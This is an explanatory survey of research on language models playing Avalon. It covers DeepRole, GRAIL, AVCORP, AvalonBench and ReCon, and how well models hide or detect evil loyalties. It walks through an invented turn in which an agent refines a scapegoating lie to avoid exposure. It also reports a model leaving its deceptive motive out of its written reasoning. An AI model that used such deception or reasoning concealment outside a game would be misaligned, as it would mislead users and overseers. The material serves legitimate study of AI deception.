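Serrino and colleagues conclude that DeepRole is better than people both as a teammate and as an opponent. The evidence is good for tables of DeepRole agents, where people could gain nothing from talking to the programs. It is weaker for tables of people, where DeepRole's lead of about 8 points as an evil player is roughly one standard error and could easily be due to chance.

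When DeepRole filled all five seats, good won 34.4% of games. That is about half of what it would win under perfect play with a mediator, and not much more than the 30% it would win without Merlin. So much of Merlin's value seems to depend on having a safe way to share information, although DeepRole's good side may also have played below its best. Good did slightly better among five people who could chat, winning 40.3% of games. Evil's 59.7% was still far above the third it would win under perfect play with a mediator. A high win rate for evil, including when language models play, may therefore reflect good's failure to share what Merlin knows more than evil's skill at hiding.

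Without a mediator, Merlin can also use votes as a disguise. One human player recorded a game with commentary in which a teammate kept rejecting teams that the player had worked out were clean. The teammate turned out to be Merlin, apparently voting that way to seem ignorant. In another recorded game, a human Merlin repeatedly proposed clean teams, and the DeepRole Assassin correctly identified that player at the end.

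Human evil players gave themselves away through their actions as well. Serrino and colleagues fed DeepRole the proposals, votes and mission results from games played only by people, as a good player would have seen them. The probability it assigned to the true evil pair rose as the games went on, although it had never trained on human play and had no access to the chat. It rose fastest in games that good won on the missions. The experiment doesn't show how much of the rise came from votes and how much from failed missions.

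## How much talk, votes and mission results give away

DeepRole never read the chat, so its growing confidence about the true evil pair came entirely from what the players did. To estimate how much talk gives away, researchers have let a model read some parts of a game and not others. The results depend heavily on how well the model can use what it reads.

### Reading 20 human games in 2023

In *Long-Horizon Dialogue Understanding for Role Identification in the Game of Avalon*, Stepputtis, Campbell and colleagues recorded 20 games among 30 people. Six people played each game, as Merlin, Percival, two servants, Morgana and the Assassin. They typed their messages in turn on a website, so the transcript contains everything they said. Games lasted 72 minutes on average and produced 2,384 messages in total. Evil won 13 games, nine of them because the Assassin identified Merlin.

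Stepputtis and colleagues then had three language models guess every player's role as outside observers. Each model read the chat alone, the game state alone, or both. The game state lists the teams, approval votes and mission results in short sentences.

They also varied how much of the game a model could see. One version of the prompt contained the whole game so far, 2,844 tokens (word fragments) on average. The other contained only the latest round of discussion and the model's own guesses from the round before, a total of 974 tokens. With the shorter version, a model can't compare what a player says now with what that player said two missions earlier.

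The table gives F1 scores for six games that the researchers set aside for testing. Missed evil players and false accusations both lower the score.

| What the model read | GPT-4, latest round | GPT-4, full history | GPT-3.5, latest round | GPT-3.5, full history | Llama-2, latest round | Llama-2, full history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat only | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.27 |
| Game state only | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.34 |
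| Both | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.22 |

Random guessing scores 0.34. People who hadn't played in these games, and who read the complete recordings, scored 0.72.

GPT-4, the strongest of the three models, relied almost entirely on the chat. With the full history, it scored 0.55 from the chat alone and only 0.58 when votes and missions were added. It did no better than random guessing from votes and missions alone.

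Votes and missions can still contain a good deal of evidence, since DeepRole found it in the same kind of record. GPT-4 was probably bad at using this evidence, and the prompt made it harder by telling the model to list the roles without any explanation. Learning from a failed mission requires going through the possible evil pairs and ruling some out, which GPT-4 had no room to do in writing. A reader can notice an evasive message without working through steps like these.

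Knowing the rules wasn't enough either. Stepputtis and colleagues quizzed the models about Avalon and judged GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 to be familiar with it, but not Llama-2. Yet when given the full game state without the chat, GPT-3.5 scored 0.30, lower than Llama-2's 0.34.

The longer history helped GPT-4 in all three conditions but hurt each of the weaker models in two of them. Small differences in the table mean little, because the six games contain only 12 evil players and running each model ten times didn't add any. The gap between the models and the human readers is more reliable. The transcripts contained much more evidence against the evil players than language models could find in 2023, and all three models are now long out of date.

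In the recordings, evil players who lied more often were more likely to identify Merlin correctly (p = 0.015). Stepputtis and colleagues suspect that Merlin gets drawn into correcting the lies and so reveals knowledge that a servant wouldn't have. That explanation is plausible, but the correlation is one of several that they report from only 20 games, so it may not hold up in a larger sample.

### GRAIL: probabilities from the record, hints from the talk

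If language models are poor at working through votes and missions, another program could do it for them. Rahimirad and colleagues illustrate the problem with a puzzle in which two of five players are evil. Alice and Bob go on a mission that fails, then Carol and Dave go on another that fails. Each team must have included one of the two evil players, so Eve is certainly good. DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of working before it answers, but its versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters still got this wrong. The sample answer in the paper gives every player a 50% chance of being evil.

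Rahimirad and colleagues built an agent called GRAIL that plays only as an ordinary good player, in the six-player version without special roles. It keeps its beliefs in a *factor graph*, a network that connects the unknown roles to the known events and scores how well any assignment of roles fits them. After each new event, it works as follows:

1. A small neural network looks at the teams, votes and mission results so far and estimates how likely each player is to be evil. Rahimirad and colleagues trained it on more than 100,000 online games without any chat, although they found that 2,500 to 5,000 games would have been enough. During training they hid the later missions, so that the network learned to judge unfinished games.
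2. A language model reads the chat, along with GRAIL's current belief about a player, and answers only whether that belief should be higher, lower or the same. "Higher" sets the player's prior probability of being evil to 0.5 + β, "lower" sets it to 0.5 − β, and "the same" leaves it at 0.5. The researchers keep β close to 0 early in the game, when there is little to go on, and increase it later.
3. The factor graph combines the two and allows only assignments with exactly two evil players. For each player, it compares the most plausible assignment in which that player is evil with the most plausible one in which that player is good. The result is GRAIL's new belief. The method, max-product belief propagation, is approximate.
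4. GRAIL proposes or approves a team only if it thinks every member is more likely good than evil. The language model also receives the beliefs and writes GRAIL's next message from them.

Rahimirad and colleagues ask for "higher" or "lower" because language models often handle numbers badly. This also limits what an evil player can achieve by talking well. When β is small, talk changes GRAIL's decision only in close cases. Suppose β is 0.1, and ignore for simplicity the rule that exactly two players are evil. If the record alone gives a player an 80% chance of being evil, the odds are 4 to 1. A convincing defence gets the answer "lower", which multiplies the odds by 0.4/0.6 and reduces the chance to about 73%. GRAIL still keeps the player off its teams. If the record gave 50%, the same defence would reduce it to 40%, and GRAIL might include the player.

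The researchers then played teams of four identical good agents against teams of two identical evil ones, with 20 games per pairing. ReCon is their version of Wang and colleagues' agent. Both ReCon and GRAIL ran on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model that doesn't write out long reasoning by itself.

| Good team | Good wins against ReCon | Against DeepSeek-R1 | Against o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAIL | 45% | 70% | 90% |
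| DeepSeek-R1 (full size) | 35% | 70% | 90% |
| ReCon | 15% | 50% | 25% |
| o4-mini | 5% | 25% | 50% |

Including games against an evil team that acts at random, GRAIL won 60 of its 80 games and the full-size DeepSeek-R1 won 57. That difference is too small to show which is better, but GRAIL produced less than a tenth as much text. GRAIL also helped weaker teammates. A team of four ReCon agents won 20% of its games against ReCon and o4-mini, and replacing two of the four with GRAIL raised the win rate to 43%.

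Every good team in the table did worst against evil players built on ReCon. The win rates don't show whether those players talked more convincingly, voted more carefully or timed their sabotage better.

Rahimirad and colleagues also tested GRAIL in a controlled study with novice human players. It won 67% of its games, and they describe it as the first language agent to beat people in such a study. Participants rated its contributions and helpfulness above those of agents based on reasoning models, and in many cases above those of other people.

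GRAIL's success depended heavily on its opponents' mistakes. According to Carminati and colleagues' figures, the good team would win at most a third of six-player games of this kind against an evil team that played perfectly. GRAIL won twice that share, so its opponents must have given away their identities, sabotaged missions at bad moments, or both. Experienced evil players would probably do better against it.

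### Spotting a single lie

GRAIL's language model judges a player on the whole conversation. *Looking Into The Past* (Clay, Jimenez-Ruiz and Madhyastha, 2026) reuses the 20 human games from 2023 for a narrower task, deciding whether a single message is deceptive. The study gave Gemini 2.0 Flash, a cheap Google model, either the message alone or the message with all the earlier chat, but no votes or mission results.

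Adding the earlier chat raised the share of correct answers from 37.8% to 69.5%. Clay and colleagues' other figures hardly support their conclusion that context improves the detection of deceptive messages. About 82% of the messages are truthful, so a program that always answers "truthful" scores about 82%. RoBERTa, an older and much smaller model that they also tested, gave that answer every time.

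Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the success rates on truthful and deceptive messages, so that guessing scores 50%. On this measure, Gemini went from 52.0% to 52.5%. The two measures together show what changed. Let *t* be the share of truthful messages that Gemini labelled correctly and *d* the share of deceptive ones. Without the earlier chat:

0.82*t* + 0.18*d* = 0.378 and (*t* + *d*)/2 = 0.520

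This gives *t* ≈ 0.30 and *d* ≈ 0.74. The same calculation for the version with the earlier chat gives *t* ≈ 0.79 and *d* ≈ 0.26. With the earlier chat, Gemini labelled most messages truthful instead of deceptive, but in both versions it was barely better than chance at telling them apart. Clay and colleagues do note that it got worse at recognising deceptive messages.

The labels may cause some of the difficulty. Stepputtis and colleagues gave deception labels only to evil players' messages, so when Merlin feigns ignorance, the message counts as truthful. Clay and colleagues chose Avalon partly because both sides have reasons to lie, but a test that uses these labels can't detect the good side's lies. They also tried to label messages themselves and found it hard.

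Evil players may be easier to identify than lies. In the 2023 experiment, GPT-4 did better than chance at finding evil players from the same chat. It had about 20 messages per player in an average game, and players can reveal their side through true statements too, for example by always defending the same person. A lie that fits the cover story looks much like what an honest player would have said.

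### From what players say to why they say it

A label such as "deceptive" doesn't explain what the speaker hoped to achieve. In *AVCORP*, Saad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a collection of 250 artificial five-player games to train models to connect such labels to the speaker's goals. The games have no special roles, and one good player in each serves as the Investigator.

A program first fixed the roles, teams, votes and mission results. Language models then wrote the discussion after each mission, in which each of the four other players had to use one of 37 tactics. The tactics vary in the speaker's attitude to the truth, from open sharing to outright falsehood, and in the speaker's aim, from cooperation to sabotage. For instance, *cherry-picking* means selecting only favourable evidence for personal advantage, and *deflection* means shifting suspicion onto someone else to protect oneself.

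GPT-5.4 played the Investigator. It saw the record and the discussion, but not the roles or the tactics. After each mission it wrote a private analysis that includes, for every other player:

- an innocent and a guilty explanation of what the player has said and done
- one of five levels of suspicion
- what the player seems to believe
- for strong suspects only, what the player wants the Investigator to believe, and why

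In one game, a two-player mission fails. A good player accuses one of the evil players, who deflects, while the other evil player talks about being the right person to lead next. The Investigator strongly suspects the accused player and infers that they answered vaguely to keep things ambiguous so that the accusation comes later.

By the end of the game, the analyses named both evil players in 233 of the 250 games, or 93%. Picking two of the four other players at random would succeed in 17%. Saad and colleagues generated two analyses for each round and kept the better one. When both met all the formal criteria (79% of cases), a judge model that knew the roles picked the one closer to the truth. This must have raised the 93% somewhat, though perhaps not by much, since two people who didn't know the roles compared 100 of these pairs and each agreed with the judge's choice at least 96 times.

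Saad and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 225 of the games, first to imitate the analyses and then, through reinforcement learning, to name the right players. One variant also learned to label each speaker's tactic. They tested the models on the remaining 25 artificial games and on the 20 human games from 2023, where the model took the position of a loyal servant. The table gives results for the better of their two reward schemes.

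| Version of Qwen3-8B | Artificial games with exactly the two evil players named | Human games with exactly the two evil players named | F1 over all rounds of the human games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, analysis only | 24% | 40% | 0.46 |
| Untrained, analysis and tactics | 48% | 20% | 0.43 |
| Trained, analysis only (average of three runs) | 64% | 40% | 0.60 |
| Trained, analysis and tactics (one run) | 72% | 35% | 0.58 |

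The best trained model solved 18 of the 25 artificial games. Claude Opus 5.5, which had no such training, also solved 18, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 16, Gemini 3.1 Pro 14 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 12. The trained model's result is impressive for its small size, but it had the advantage of training on 225 games from the same generator.

The evidence that learning tactics helps is weak. It made a difference of two games out of 25 on the artificial games, and the variant without tactics did slightly better on the human games. Training with or without tactics improved the guesses during human games but did not reliably improve the final verdicts. Across all the training methods Saad and colleagues tried, models named exactly the right pair in 20% to 47% of the human games.

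People may give themselves away differently from the artificial players. *AVCORP*'s players take one turn each after every mission and speak in one to three orderly sentences. *InMind* (2025), which studies how well models capture an individual player's way of reasoning, recorded 30 six-player games among experienced people. They had at most 30 seconds per turn, spoke tersely and used jargon such as *tiao pai* and *chong piao*, whose meaning depends on the situation. An evil player can use such terms to hide their loyalty from a reader who doesn't know how people normally use them.

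### Does the talk or the record matter more?

Studies disagree about how much the talk reveals compared with the record of votes and missions. In 2023, GPT-4 got almost all its information from the talk. GRAIL uses the talk only to make small adjustments to probabilities it derives from the record, yet it matches a far more expensive reasoning model. Saad and colleagues found that mission results alone identify the evil pair in only 12 of their 250 games, so they conclude that the dialogue provides most of the evidence for the Investigator's verdicts.

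Mission results can make one pair much more likely than the others without proving that it is the right one. The Investigator solved 133 of the 135 games that evil won, but only 100 of the 115 that good won. The games that evil won contain more failed missions, so the Investigator did better when it had more failures to work with, as one would expect if mission results mattered a good deal.

The dialogue in *AVCORP* is also unusually informative because the models that wrote it knew the roles, and most of the tactics belong to only one side. The most skilled speakers used only tactics reserved for their own side, so an evil player meant to be an expert manipulator never simply shared evidence as a good player would, although human evil players can.

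Removing talk from actual play is a fairer test of how much it contributes. In He and colleagues' Resistance games, removing it lowered the good side's win rate by 11 percentage points, though good still won some games. Talk might matter less among players who vote more selectively than those models did.

It is even harder to say how much votes alone reveal. Stepputtis and colleagues always showed their models votes and mission results together, and GRAIL's network also receives both together. *AVCORP* can't be used to find out because a program cast the votes in its generated games. Every proposal passes, and 65% pass unanimously. Good players who aren't on the team may vote against it once its members have attracted enough suspicion. Evil players who aren't on the team vote against it 20% of the time if it has no evil member, and otherwise always approve.

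Under these rules, nobody is under suspicion before the first mission, so only an evil player can vote against the first team. A detector could learn to treat such a vote as proof that the player is evil, but among people it would be very weak evidence, since a careful servant may well reject a first team. Evil players under these rules also never vote against a partner's team to protect a cover story, as D had to consider doing after accusing B. *AVCORP* therefore has no such votes for testing whether a detector can identify a player who does this.

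## AvalonBench and what its scores say about concealment

Detection experiments test whether a reader can pick out the evil players, but most comparisons of models at Avalon only count how often each side wins. AvalonBench, which Light and colleagues built in 2023, set this pattern. In its best-known result, a GPT-3.5 Assassin won two games in three. The breakdown of those wins shows that they had nothing to do with the model hiding its loyalty, so the score is not evidence that it could.

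### How the agent takes a turn

In AvalonBench a language model fills one seat or all five. A round with discussion goes as follows:

1. The leader says which team it has in mind. The others comment in turn, in one sentence each, and the leader speaks again at the end. Every statement goes into the minutes of the round, which the next speaker reads.
2. To choose a team, vote, play a card or name Merlin, the model receives the prompt described earlier, with the minutes as the current discussion. It uses ReAct, a method in which a model writes out some reasoning before it commits to an action.
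3. A second model, the parser, extracts the move from the answer. It succeeded every time in pilot runs.
4. After the mission, the model writes a new summary from the old one, the minutes and the mission result.

Each summary in step 4 is built from the previous one, so a mistake in one can pass into all the later ones. In an example from Light and colleagues, a Servant who has seen two missions succeed and one fail warns in its summary that evil needs only one more failure to win, when evil needs two.

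The reasoning in step 2 stays private, because only the parsed move reaches the game. Step 1 has no private part, so the model, unlike Wang and colleagues' agent, can't reason before it speaks.

### Bots that neither hide nor look

The opponents in AvalonBench's main experiments are rule-based bots. The Servant bot keeps track of which pairs of players could be evil, as player A did in the earlier example. After a mission with *k* fail cards, it rules out every pair that had fewer than *k* members on the team. It then rates a team by the share of the remaining pairs that have no member on it, and proposes and approves only teams with the highest rating.

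Suppose player 3 is a Servant bot, so the evil pair is one of the six possible pairs among the other four players. Before the first mission, a two-player team that includes player 3 is clean, meaning it has no evil players, under three of those pairs. A team without player 3 is clean under only one. Player 3 therefore votes only for teams that include player 3. If players 1 and 2 go anyway and one fail card turns up, the bot rules out players 4 and 5 as the evil pair. On the second mission, every three-player team that includes player 3 is clean under one of the five remaining pairs, except the team of 1, 2 and 3, which can't be clean.

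The other bots are even simpler. Both evil bots approve every team that includes an evil player and reject every team that doesn't. The Assassin bot always plays a fail. The Minion bot does too, unless the Assassin is on the same team, in which case the Minion bot plays a success. If good completes three missions, the Assassin bot names a good player at random. The Merlin bot approves only teams with no evil players.

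Merlin and the two evil bots therefore vote in opposite ways on every team. Anyone who compared votes would soon notice, but none of the bots does. In 1,000 games among bots, good won 38.2%, between the 34.4% that Serrino and colleagues found when DeepRole played every seat and the 40.3% they found among people. Games in which no player conceals anything can therefore produce about the same win rate as games in which people try hard to conceal their roles.

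When Light and colleagues turn discussion on, the same language model that is being tested also writes each bot's dialogue, using the prompt for that bot's role. The bot's actions don't depend on anything said in the discussion.

### Where the Assassin's wins came from

In one set of experiments, a language model played the Assassin and bots held the other four seats.

| Assassin | Games | Evil won | By three failed missions | By naming Merlin | Share of guesses at Merlin that were right |
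|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | 1,000 | 61.8% | 42.7% | 19.1% | 33.3% |
| GPT-3.5 without discussion | 30 | 26.7% | 20.0% | 6.7% | 8.0% |
| GPT-3.5 with discussion | 30 | 66.7% | 0% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Llama2-7B with discussion | 10 | 30.0% | 0% | 30.0% | 30.0% |

GPT-3.5's 66.7% win rate is only one or two games out of 30 better than the bot's 61.8%, so the win rates don't show that it was the better Assassin. In the games with discussion, good completed three missions all 30 times, and GPT-3.5 then named Merlin correctly 20 times. Random guesses would have been right about 10 times, so this is very unlikely to be luck. Light and colleagues suspect that the models quickly give away identities when they talk.

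If so, the failure was mostly Merlin's. A bot cast Merlin's votes, but GPT-3.5 wrote Merlin's lines, and the Assassin only had to read them. The 66.7% therefore measures both how badly GPT-3.5 hid Merlin's knowledge and how well it noticed, as the Assassin, what Merlin had given away.

The four bots ignored the discussion, so nothing GPT-3.5 said as the Assassin could help it hide or turn them against it. Yet its wins on missions dropped from 6 in 30 games without discussion to none in 30 with it, a difference that chance would produce about one time in 40. The most likely explanation is that GPT-3.5 itself behaved differently after reading the discussion, perhaps by playing success more often. That would have been especially harmful on teams with both evil players, where the Minion bot plays success and leaves the fail to the Assassin.

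Without discussion, GPT-3.5 correctly identified Merlin only about twice in 24 attempts, while random guessing would have been right about eight times. Light and colleagues don't explain this. Llama2-7B guessed correctly three times out of ten, as expected from chance.

### Good players who knew more and won less

In a second set of experiments, the model replaced one of the two Servant bots. Besides the win rate, Light and colleagues recorded *deduction accuracy*, or how many of the five players' sides the Servants identified correctly. They asked the Servants for the probability that each player was good and counted 0.5 or more as "good".

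| Servant | Good won | Deduction accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Bot | 38.2% | 71.8% |
| GPT-3.5 without discussion | 11.1% | 60.7% |
| GPT-3.5 with discussion | 22.2% | 76.0% |
| Llama2-7B with discussion | 13.3% | 68.0% |

The prompt tells the model to answer 0.5 when unsure. A model that answered 0.5 for all five players would be counted as calling them all good and would score 60%, because three of them are good. Without discussion, GPT-3.5 scored barely higher. With discussion it reached 76.0%, above the bot, so the discussion revealed something about who was evil.

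This is the nearest AvalonBench comes to measuring hidden loyalty, and it doesn't track the win rate. With discussion, GPT-3.5 judged players' sides slightly better than the bot did but won far fewer games. Light and colleagues conclude that the model could work out identities but couldn't use them to make good decisions. The two remaining good players were also bots, which would have ignored any warning from GPT-3.5. Either way, evil players can win even after giving themselves away.

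The sample sizes for this table are unclear. The paper gives 30 games for GPT-3.5 and 10 for Llama2-7B, but 30 games can't produce a win rate of 11.1% or 22.2%, and 10 games can't produce 13.3%. The GPT-3.5 figures would fit 27 games.

### Sixty games with GPT-3.5 in every seat

Light and colleagues also ran 60 games of self-play with discussion, with GPT-3.5 playing every role. Evil won 50 of them (83.3%), 29 (48.3%) by failing three missions and 21 (35%) by naming Merlin. Good completed its missions in 31 games, and the Assassin correctly named Merlin in 68% of those, almost exactly the same rate as against the bots.

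With a mediator and perfect play, good would win two-thirds of its games and lose only when the Assassin correctly guessed Merlin. GPT-3.5's good side won 16.7% of its games, because it often failed on the missions and also hid Merlin badly. Fixing either weakness alone would have roughly doubled its win rate, to about 34% if the Assassin had guessed no better than chance, or about 32% if good had always completed its missions but Merlin had stayed as easy to find.

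GPT-3.5's good players had no private channels, though, so a 20% win rate is a fairer comparison than two-thirds. Good can guarantee itself 20% by sending three teams of three, agreed by seat number, while Merlin shares nothing. GPT-3.5's good side did no better than this plan, even though it also had discussion and Merlin's knowledge to draw on.

The values for perfect play are also the win rates a side can guarantee against the best possible opponents. GPT-3.5's evil players were far weaker than that, so a competent good side should have won more often than its guaranteed rate. A model that plays both sides badly could also land on two-thirds by accident, so a win rate near the value of the game wouldn't show that any player had concealed anything well.

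### What the players couldn't see and what they were told

Light and colleagues withhold individual votes in the base version of AvalonBench to be fair to the bots, which ignore them. This is a serious omission in a test of concealment. In the earlier example, D could approve B's team after accusing B, and nobody could later point to the vote. The other players would also have a record of D's accusation only if their summaries happened to mention it. An evil player's cover story therefore has to fit only the current discussion and whatever those summaries have kept.

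The same paper advises human players to give actions more weight than words, because players must vote for what they really want at least some of the time. It adds that a unanimously approved team must include an evil player, which is an overstatement. But the benchmark withholds the voting record that a model would need to apply the advice.

The prompts cause a different problem. Light and colleagues found that evil players often revealed their identity, and they say the prompt explicitly tells players not to. But the printed prompts contain only the general advice mentioned earlier and the conflicting instruction "do not pretend to be other roles". That instruction comes right after a request not to forget one's identity, so it was probably meant to stop models from losing track of which player they were.

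A model that says it is the Minion may therefore be bad at lying, or it may be following instructions. We can't tell which from the published games, where evil players also openly urge others to help a mission fail. Rerunning the same games without the sentence would help separate the two explanations. Ellawela explicitly tells evil players to deceive, so a confession in those games is harder to attribute to the instructions.

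The scores are also old, since they come from GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, which were ordinary choices in 2023 but are now several generations behind. Even if the benchmark were perfect, we could learn little about current models from these runs.

### Newer models in other arenas

Nobody appears to have published results for a 2025 or 2026 model under AvalonBench's original settings. Several projects have built similar arenas, but they changed the rules, the prompts or the opponents, so their scores aren't directly comparable with AvalonBench's.

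AvalonPlay, from *Cooperation on the Fly* (2023), was an early Avalon benchmark. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 played against each other on both sides, with 30 games per pairing. The good side wins once three of the five missions succeed, whatever happens to Merlin. In the version without discussion, players also vote in secret, so an evil player's votes can't give them away.

*Co-Evolving LLM Decision and Skill Bank Agents for Long-Horizon Tasks* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests the most recent models. Its game has the same five roles as AvalonBench. Each prompt describes the current state of the game, including the discussion history and the vote outcomes that AvalonBench withheld. The opponent was GPT-5.4. The paper gives percentages, and the counts below are worked out from them.

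| Model tested | Won as good | Won as evil |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14 of 27 (52%) | 12 of 13 (92%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9 of 32 (28%) | 12 of 18 (67%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10 of 32 (31%) | 10 of 18 (56%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12 of 32 (38%) | 8 of 18 (44%) |
| Qwen3-8B | 10 of 54 (19%) | 14 of 26 (54%) |
| Qwen3-8B trained with COS-PLAY | 18 of 67 (27%) | 21 of 33 (64%) |

Wu and colleagues propose a training method called COS-PLAY. One agent plays while a second extracts "skills" from the recorded games, which are short written procedures that the first agent can look up later. The trained model did somewhat better than the untrained one on both sides, but the differences were smaller than the uncertainty in samples of this size.

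GPT-5.4 stands out as an evil player, winning 12 of the 13 games recorded from an evil seat, although 13 games is not many. The choice of opponent suggests that GPT-5.4 was playing against itself. If so, evil should win about equally often whichever seat the researchers recorded, yet it won only 13 of the 27 games recorded from a good seat. Chance would produce a gap this large about once in a hundred times, so the conditions may have differed.

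Even if GPT-5.4's lead is real, it may not come from better concealment. Wu and colleagues don't separate evil's wins on missions from its wins by naming Merlin, a distinction that showed the obvious reading of GPT-3.5's score was wrong. A model could win 92% of its games as evil because it hid its loyalty, because it spotted Merlin, or because the good players made poor use of what they knew.

Resistance and Saad and colleagues' artificial games have no Merlin, so evil can win only on missions. This removes one of these explanations, but the win rate still depends on how both sides play, and the game no longer tests whether a good player can keep a secret.

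### When the good side wins

Evil won five out of every six games in AvalonBench's self-play. Two years later, *The Stackelberg Speaker* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) ran a larger experiment of 500 five-player games on Gemini 2.5 Flash. It filled each seat with an agent drawn at random from six types, and good won most of the games.

| Agent | Won as good | Won as evil |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 70.5% | 16.0% |
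| ReCon (Wang and colleagues' agent) | 73.2% | 19.5% |
| LASI | 71.8% | 25.0% |
| Strategist | 77.6% | 27.0% |
| ReAct with Refiner | 73.1% | 30.9% |
| Strategist with Refiner | 78.5% | 35.2% |

Evil won only about a quarter of the games, which is surprisingly low if the Assassin had the usual last guess. An Assassin who picked one of the three good players at random would win a third of the games in which good completed its missions, so evil would win at least a third of all games even if it never won on missions. The Assassins must therefore have done worse than random guessing.

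GPT-3.5 had found Merlin about twice as often as chance would. Relative to chance, the Assassins in 2025 found Merlin much less often. The Merlins may have sounded more like Servants, or the Assassins may have picked Servants whose confidence made them look like Merlin. The win rates can't distinguish these explanations. The prompts and agents also differed, so the change may not be due to the model alone.

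The Refiner in the last two rows is a small model that rewords what an agent is about to say. For each turn, the agent's main model writes three desired replies from the next player and three undesired ones. Training rewards the Refiner for wording that makes the desired replies more likely and the undesired ones less likely, as estimated by a larger model that stands in for the next player.

Rewording raised the ReAct agent's win rate as evil from 16.0% to 30.9%, but raised its win rate as good by less than three points. Zhang, Ye and colleagues also had whole teams play against a ReAct team, with 50 games per setting. In those games, the evil team won 16% with its original wording and 50% with the Refiner, while the good team won 72% either way.

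Unlike AvalonBench's bots, these opponents could be swayed by what evil players said, and better wording clearly helped. But the reward covers only the next player's reply, so nothing in the training discourages a statement that gets a favorable reply now but contradicts the speaker's vote two missions later. The results show that evil players became more persuasive, but they don't show whether those players kept a consistent cover story.

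Arenas that include people may not test models as hidden players. In Rahimirad and colleagues' study, 44 people took part in 15 sessions of two games each. A game normally seated three people and three AI agents. The agents were always good, so people held both evil roles and the win rates don't measure whether a model can deceive human players.

### Training on wins alone

Win rates are also awkward to train on. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, who trained small open models on several hidden-role games, first tried a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. When the model rotated through Avalon's roles, its average reward rose from about 0.23 to 0.39, but the average over the whole run was only 0.25. A win might come from a good lie, a partner's sabotage or another player's mistake, and the reward doesn't show which of the model's own actions helped.

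The researchers then kept the model in one role throughout training. Results were still noisy for Merlin, Servant and Minion, and only the Assassin improved steadily. The Assassin's answers also became much shorter. It often just agreed with the others during the missions and votes, and focused on naming Merlin. Training for wins had led it to win the same way GPT-3.5 did in AvalonBench.

Saying almost nothing may be a good way for a player to hide their role, because it leaves few claims to contradict. Equally, the untrained language models in the other seats may not have treated silence as suspicious. If a player only ever agreed with the others, people who play Avalon regularly would probably ask that player to explain at least one vote.

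## Recursive contemplation prompting

In AvalonBench, a player can't think privately before it speaks. Wang and colleagues make this possible with a method they call recursive contemplation, or ReCon, which takes the model through a fixed series of prompts each time it has to speak and requires no training. The player guesses the others' roles, plans in private, drafts a statement, predicts how the others will take it and rewrites it. The others see only the rewritten statement.

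Three kinds of failure motivated the design. In one example, the Assassin argued that a team needed an evil player for balance, and a good player agreed, believing that evil players could help a mission succeed. In another, Merlin objected to a team by saying that he was Merlin and knew it had an evil member. Both failures occurred even with chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model reasons step by step before it answers. In the third, Morgana left her partner off a team to gain trust but didn't mention this motive in her written reasoning, so the people running the model couldn't have learned of it there.

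### From a private guess to a public statement

Suppose it is player *k*'s turn. *H* is the public log of the game so far, *Iₖ* is what *k*'s role tells *k* in private, *Gₖ* is *k*'s latest guess at everyone's role, and *p* is the prompt for the current task, such as discussing a proposed team. Wang and colleagues describe the turn in six equations, which appear here with shorter function names:

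1. *Gₖ′* ~ Guess(*H*, *Iₖ*, *Gₖ*). The player updates its guess of the others' roles, and *Gₖ′* replaces *Gₖ*.
2. *Tₖ* ~ Think(*H*, *Iₖ*, *Gₖ′*, *p*). The player thinks privately about the situation.
3. *Sₖ* ~ Speak(*Tₖ*, *Gₖ′*, *H*, *Iₖ*, *p*). The player drafts a statement.
4. *Oₖ* ~ Predict(*Sₖ*, *Iₖ*, *H*). The player predicts how each role, good or evil, would take the draft.
5. *Tₖ′*, *Sₖ′* ~ Refine(*Tₖ*, *Sₖ*, *H*, *Oₖ*, *Iₖ*, *p*). The player revises both the thought and the statement.
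6. *H* ← *H* ∪ {*Sₖ′*}. The revised statement goes into the public log.

The sign ~ means that the model generates the text on the left from the material in brackets, with some randomness. In step 1, the *first-order perspective step*, the player asks what roles the others have. In step 4, the *second-order perspective step*, it asks what the others will think of it. Wang and colleagues call steps 1 to 3 formulation and steps 4 and 5 refinement. One prompt covers steps 2 and 3, so each statement takes four prompts, and a round of discussion among six players takes 24.

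The model marks each role guess only as "Certain" or "Unknown", whereas DeepRole keeps a probability for each of 60 possible deals. The prompt also warns players to be wary of anyone who has openly claimed or hinted at an evil role. This would be odd advice for human players, and it suggests that some of the models had been revealing that they were evil.

### A draft that gives too much away

The running example of players A to E can show what the second-order step is for. A and D went on the first mission, which succeeded. A, B and D went on the second, and one fail card turned up. D played it, and E is D's evil partner. The turn below is invented for illustration.

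| Step | What D's model might write |
|---|---|
| 1. Guess | E is evil: certain. A, B and C are good: certain. Which of them is Merlin: unknown. |
| 2. Think | Someone has to take the blame for the failure. A has some reason to trust me, so I should blame B. |
| 3. Draft | "A is definitely good, so B must have failed the mission." |
| 4. Predict | A good player in my place would suspect both A and B. The others will ask how I can be sure about A. |
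| 5. Revise | Keep blaming B, but for a reason anyone could have. "It was A or B. A was on the mission that succeeded, so I suspect B more." |
| 6. Publish | Only the revised statement enters the log. |

The draft depends on the fact that A is good, which D knows only because D is evil. Merlin would also know this, so A might briefly mistake D for Merlin, but B knows that the accusation is false and that Merlin wouldn't make it. The revised statement still accuses an innocent player, but it no longer shows that D knows more than a servant could, because D now cites a mission result that everyone has seen.

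This works only if step 4 detects the problem. The first three steps make such a slip more likely in one respect, because they put D's secret knowledge into the text the model uses to write its draft.

### What the player forgets

Of the information that changes during the game, only the public log and the latest role guess carry over to D's next turn. The program also supplies D's role information again. In the equations, the private thoughts, first draft and predicted reactions don't carry over.

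D's reason for choosing B as the scapegoat is therefore lost. When B proposes a team of B and E for the third mission, D's model can read in the log that D accused B, and in its role guess that B is good and E is evil, but it has to work out again that D can't easily approve this team. The role guess doesn't help because it records only what D believes about the others, not what D has pretended to believe. These are mostly the same for an ordinary servant but often opposite for an evil player, whose cover story exists only in the log.

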